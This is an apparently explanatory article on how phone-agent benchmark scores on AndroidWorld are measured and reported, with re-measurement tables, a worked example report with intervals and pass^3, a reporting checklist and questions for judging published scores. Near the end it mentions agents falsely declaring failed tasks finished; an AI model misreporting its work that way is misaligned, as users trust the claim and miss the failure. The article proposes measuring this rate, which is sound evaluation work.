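Minitap's test had an unusually high step limit. In 35 of its 341 successful runs, the agent used more actions than AndroidWorld's own limit allows. Counting those runs as failures would reduce the agent's average success rate from 98% to 88%, though it might have used fewer actions under that limit.

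*AndroidFlux* (2026), which studies how phone agents recover from mistakes, gives new measurements for several published models:

| Model | Published score | First measurement | Second measurement, in Docker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 67.9% | 66.4% | 67.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 69.8% | 70.7% | 63.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 69.0% | 69.8% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 69.4% | 75.9% | 66.4% |

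The smallest model ranked last in the first measurement and top in the second. The largest completed 88 tasks in the first and 77 in the second. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* measured an average of 69.3% for that model across its three named seeds, almost exactly the published score.

The scores that model developers announce often differ by no more than this. H Company's *Holo3.1* (2026) gives a best AndroidWorld score of 79.3%. AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.8 27B*, a copy of the model card for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, lists 81.9% for that model and 81.0% for Qwen3.7-Plus. The two Qwen models differ by the equivalent of one task in 116, and Qwen3.8-27B and Holo3.1 differ by the equivalent of three.

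### A report for one imaginary agent

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on four templates and runs each template once on each of 40 held-out seeds, numbered 501 to 540. The evaluator computes the success rates and their Wilson intervals from these first runs.

To measure pass^3, the evaluator runs the instances from seeds 501 to 510 twice more. The evaluator then finds the group of parameters with the lowest success rate in each template and retests that group on 20 new instances from seeds 601 onwards.

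| Template | Success rate, 40 instances | 95% interval | pass^3, 10 instances | Worst group, retested on 20 new instances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send a text message | 95% | 83% to 99% | 90% | Long messages: 90% |
| Edit a note | 85% | 71% to 93% | 70% | Replacing text: 65% |
| Delete files | 78% | 62% to 88% | 60% | Seven to nine files: 45% |
| Add an expense | 65% | 50% to 78% | 50% | Hidden category: 35% |
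| Average of the four | 81% | 75% to 87% | 68% | |

The whole test takes 320 runs. At the OSWorld prices and speeds given earlier, it would cost about $35 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and take 11 hours on one emulator.

The table shows that the agent is mostly reliable for sending text messages but not for logging expenses. The average success rate of four in five hides this difference. The retest of hidden categories has only 20 runs, so the true rate there could be from 18% to 57%. The pass^3 figures for single templates are even less precise, and the average of 68% still has an interval from 52% to 80%. The interval for the overall average covers new instances of these four templates, not other tasks.

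The table needs a short note with the details that a second laboratory would want:

- the exact version of the agent, its model and its settings, with the date of the test
- the version of the benchmark, and any changes to its set-up code or checks
- the development seeds and the held-out seeds, with a file of the drawn parameters
- the limits on steps and time
- the rule for discarding and repeating runs, and how many runs it affected
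- the result of every single run

*Coati* also reports how often an agent declared a task finished that had failed the check. This false-completion rate would be a useful extra column, since users won't look for the mistake if they believe the agent.

### Questions to ask of a score without these details

Most published scores come with much less information, but a few questions help to judge what they are worth.

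- **Is it the success rate of a single attempt?** A pass@3 of 97% can belong to an agent that succeeds 93% of the time, as in Midscene's test.
- **How many instances of each template did the agent attempt?** If an AndroidWorld score comes without any mention of seeds, one instance per template is the safest assumption, because it is the default.
- **Did repeated runs use the same instances?** If they did, the spread between them covers only run-to-run noise.
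- **Had the developers seen those instances before?** Seed 30 is in so many papers that it can hardly count as held out for anyone.
- **What did the agent have access to, and how many steps could it take?** A different interface or limit can change a score by 10 points or more.
- **Who ran the test, and did they change the benchmark?** Some changes repair real faults, but the score is then no longer comparable with one from the original version.
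- **How many tasks does the lead amount to?** On AndroidWorld, one task is worth 0.9 points. A single pass at 93.1% has a 95% interval from 87% to 96%.
- **Are the results for each task available?** With them, a reader can run a paired comparison or look up the tasks that matter to them. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* could fill in its detailed columns only for agents it had run itself, because the other leaderboard entries came without results for each task.
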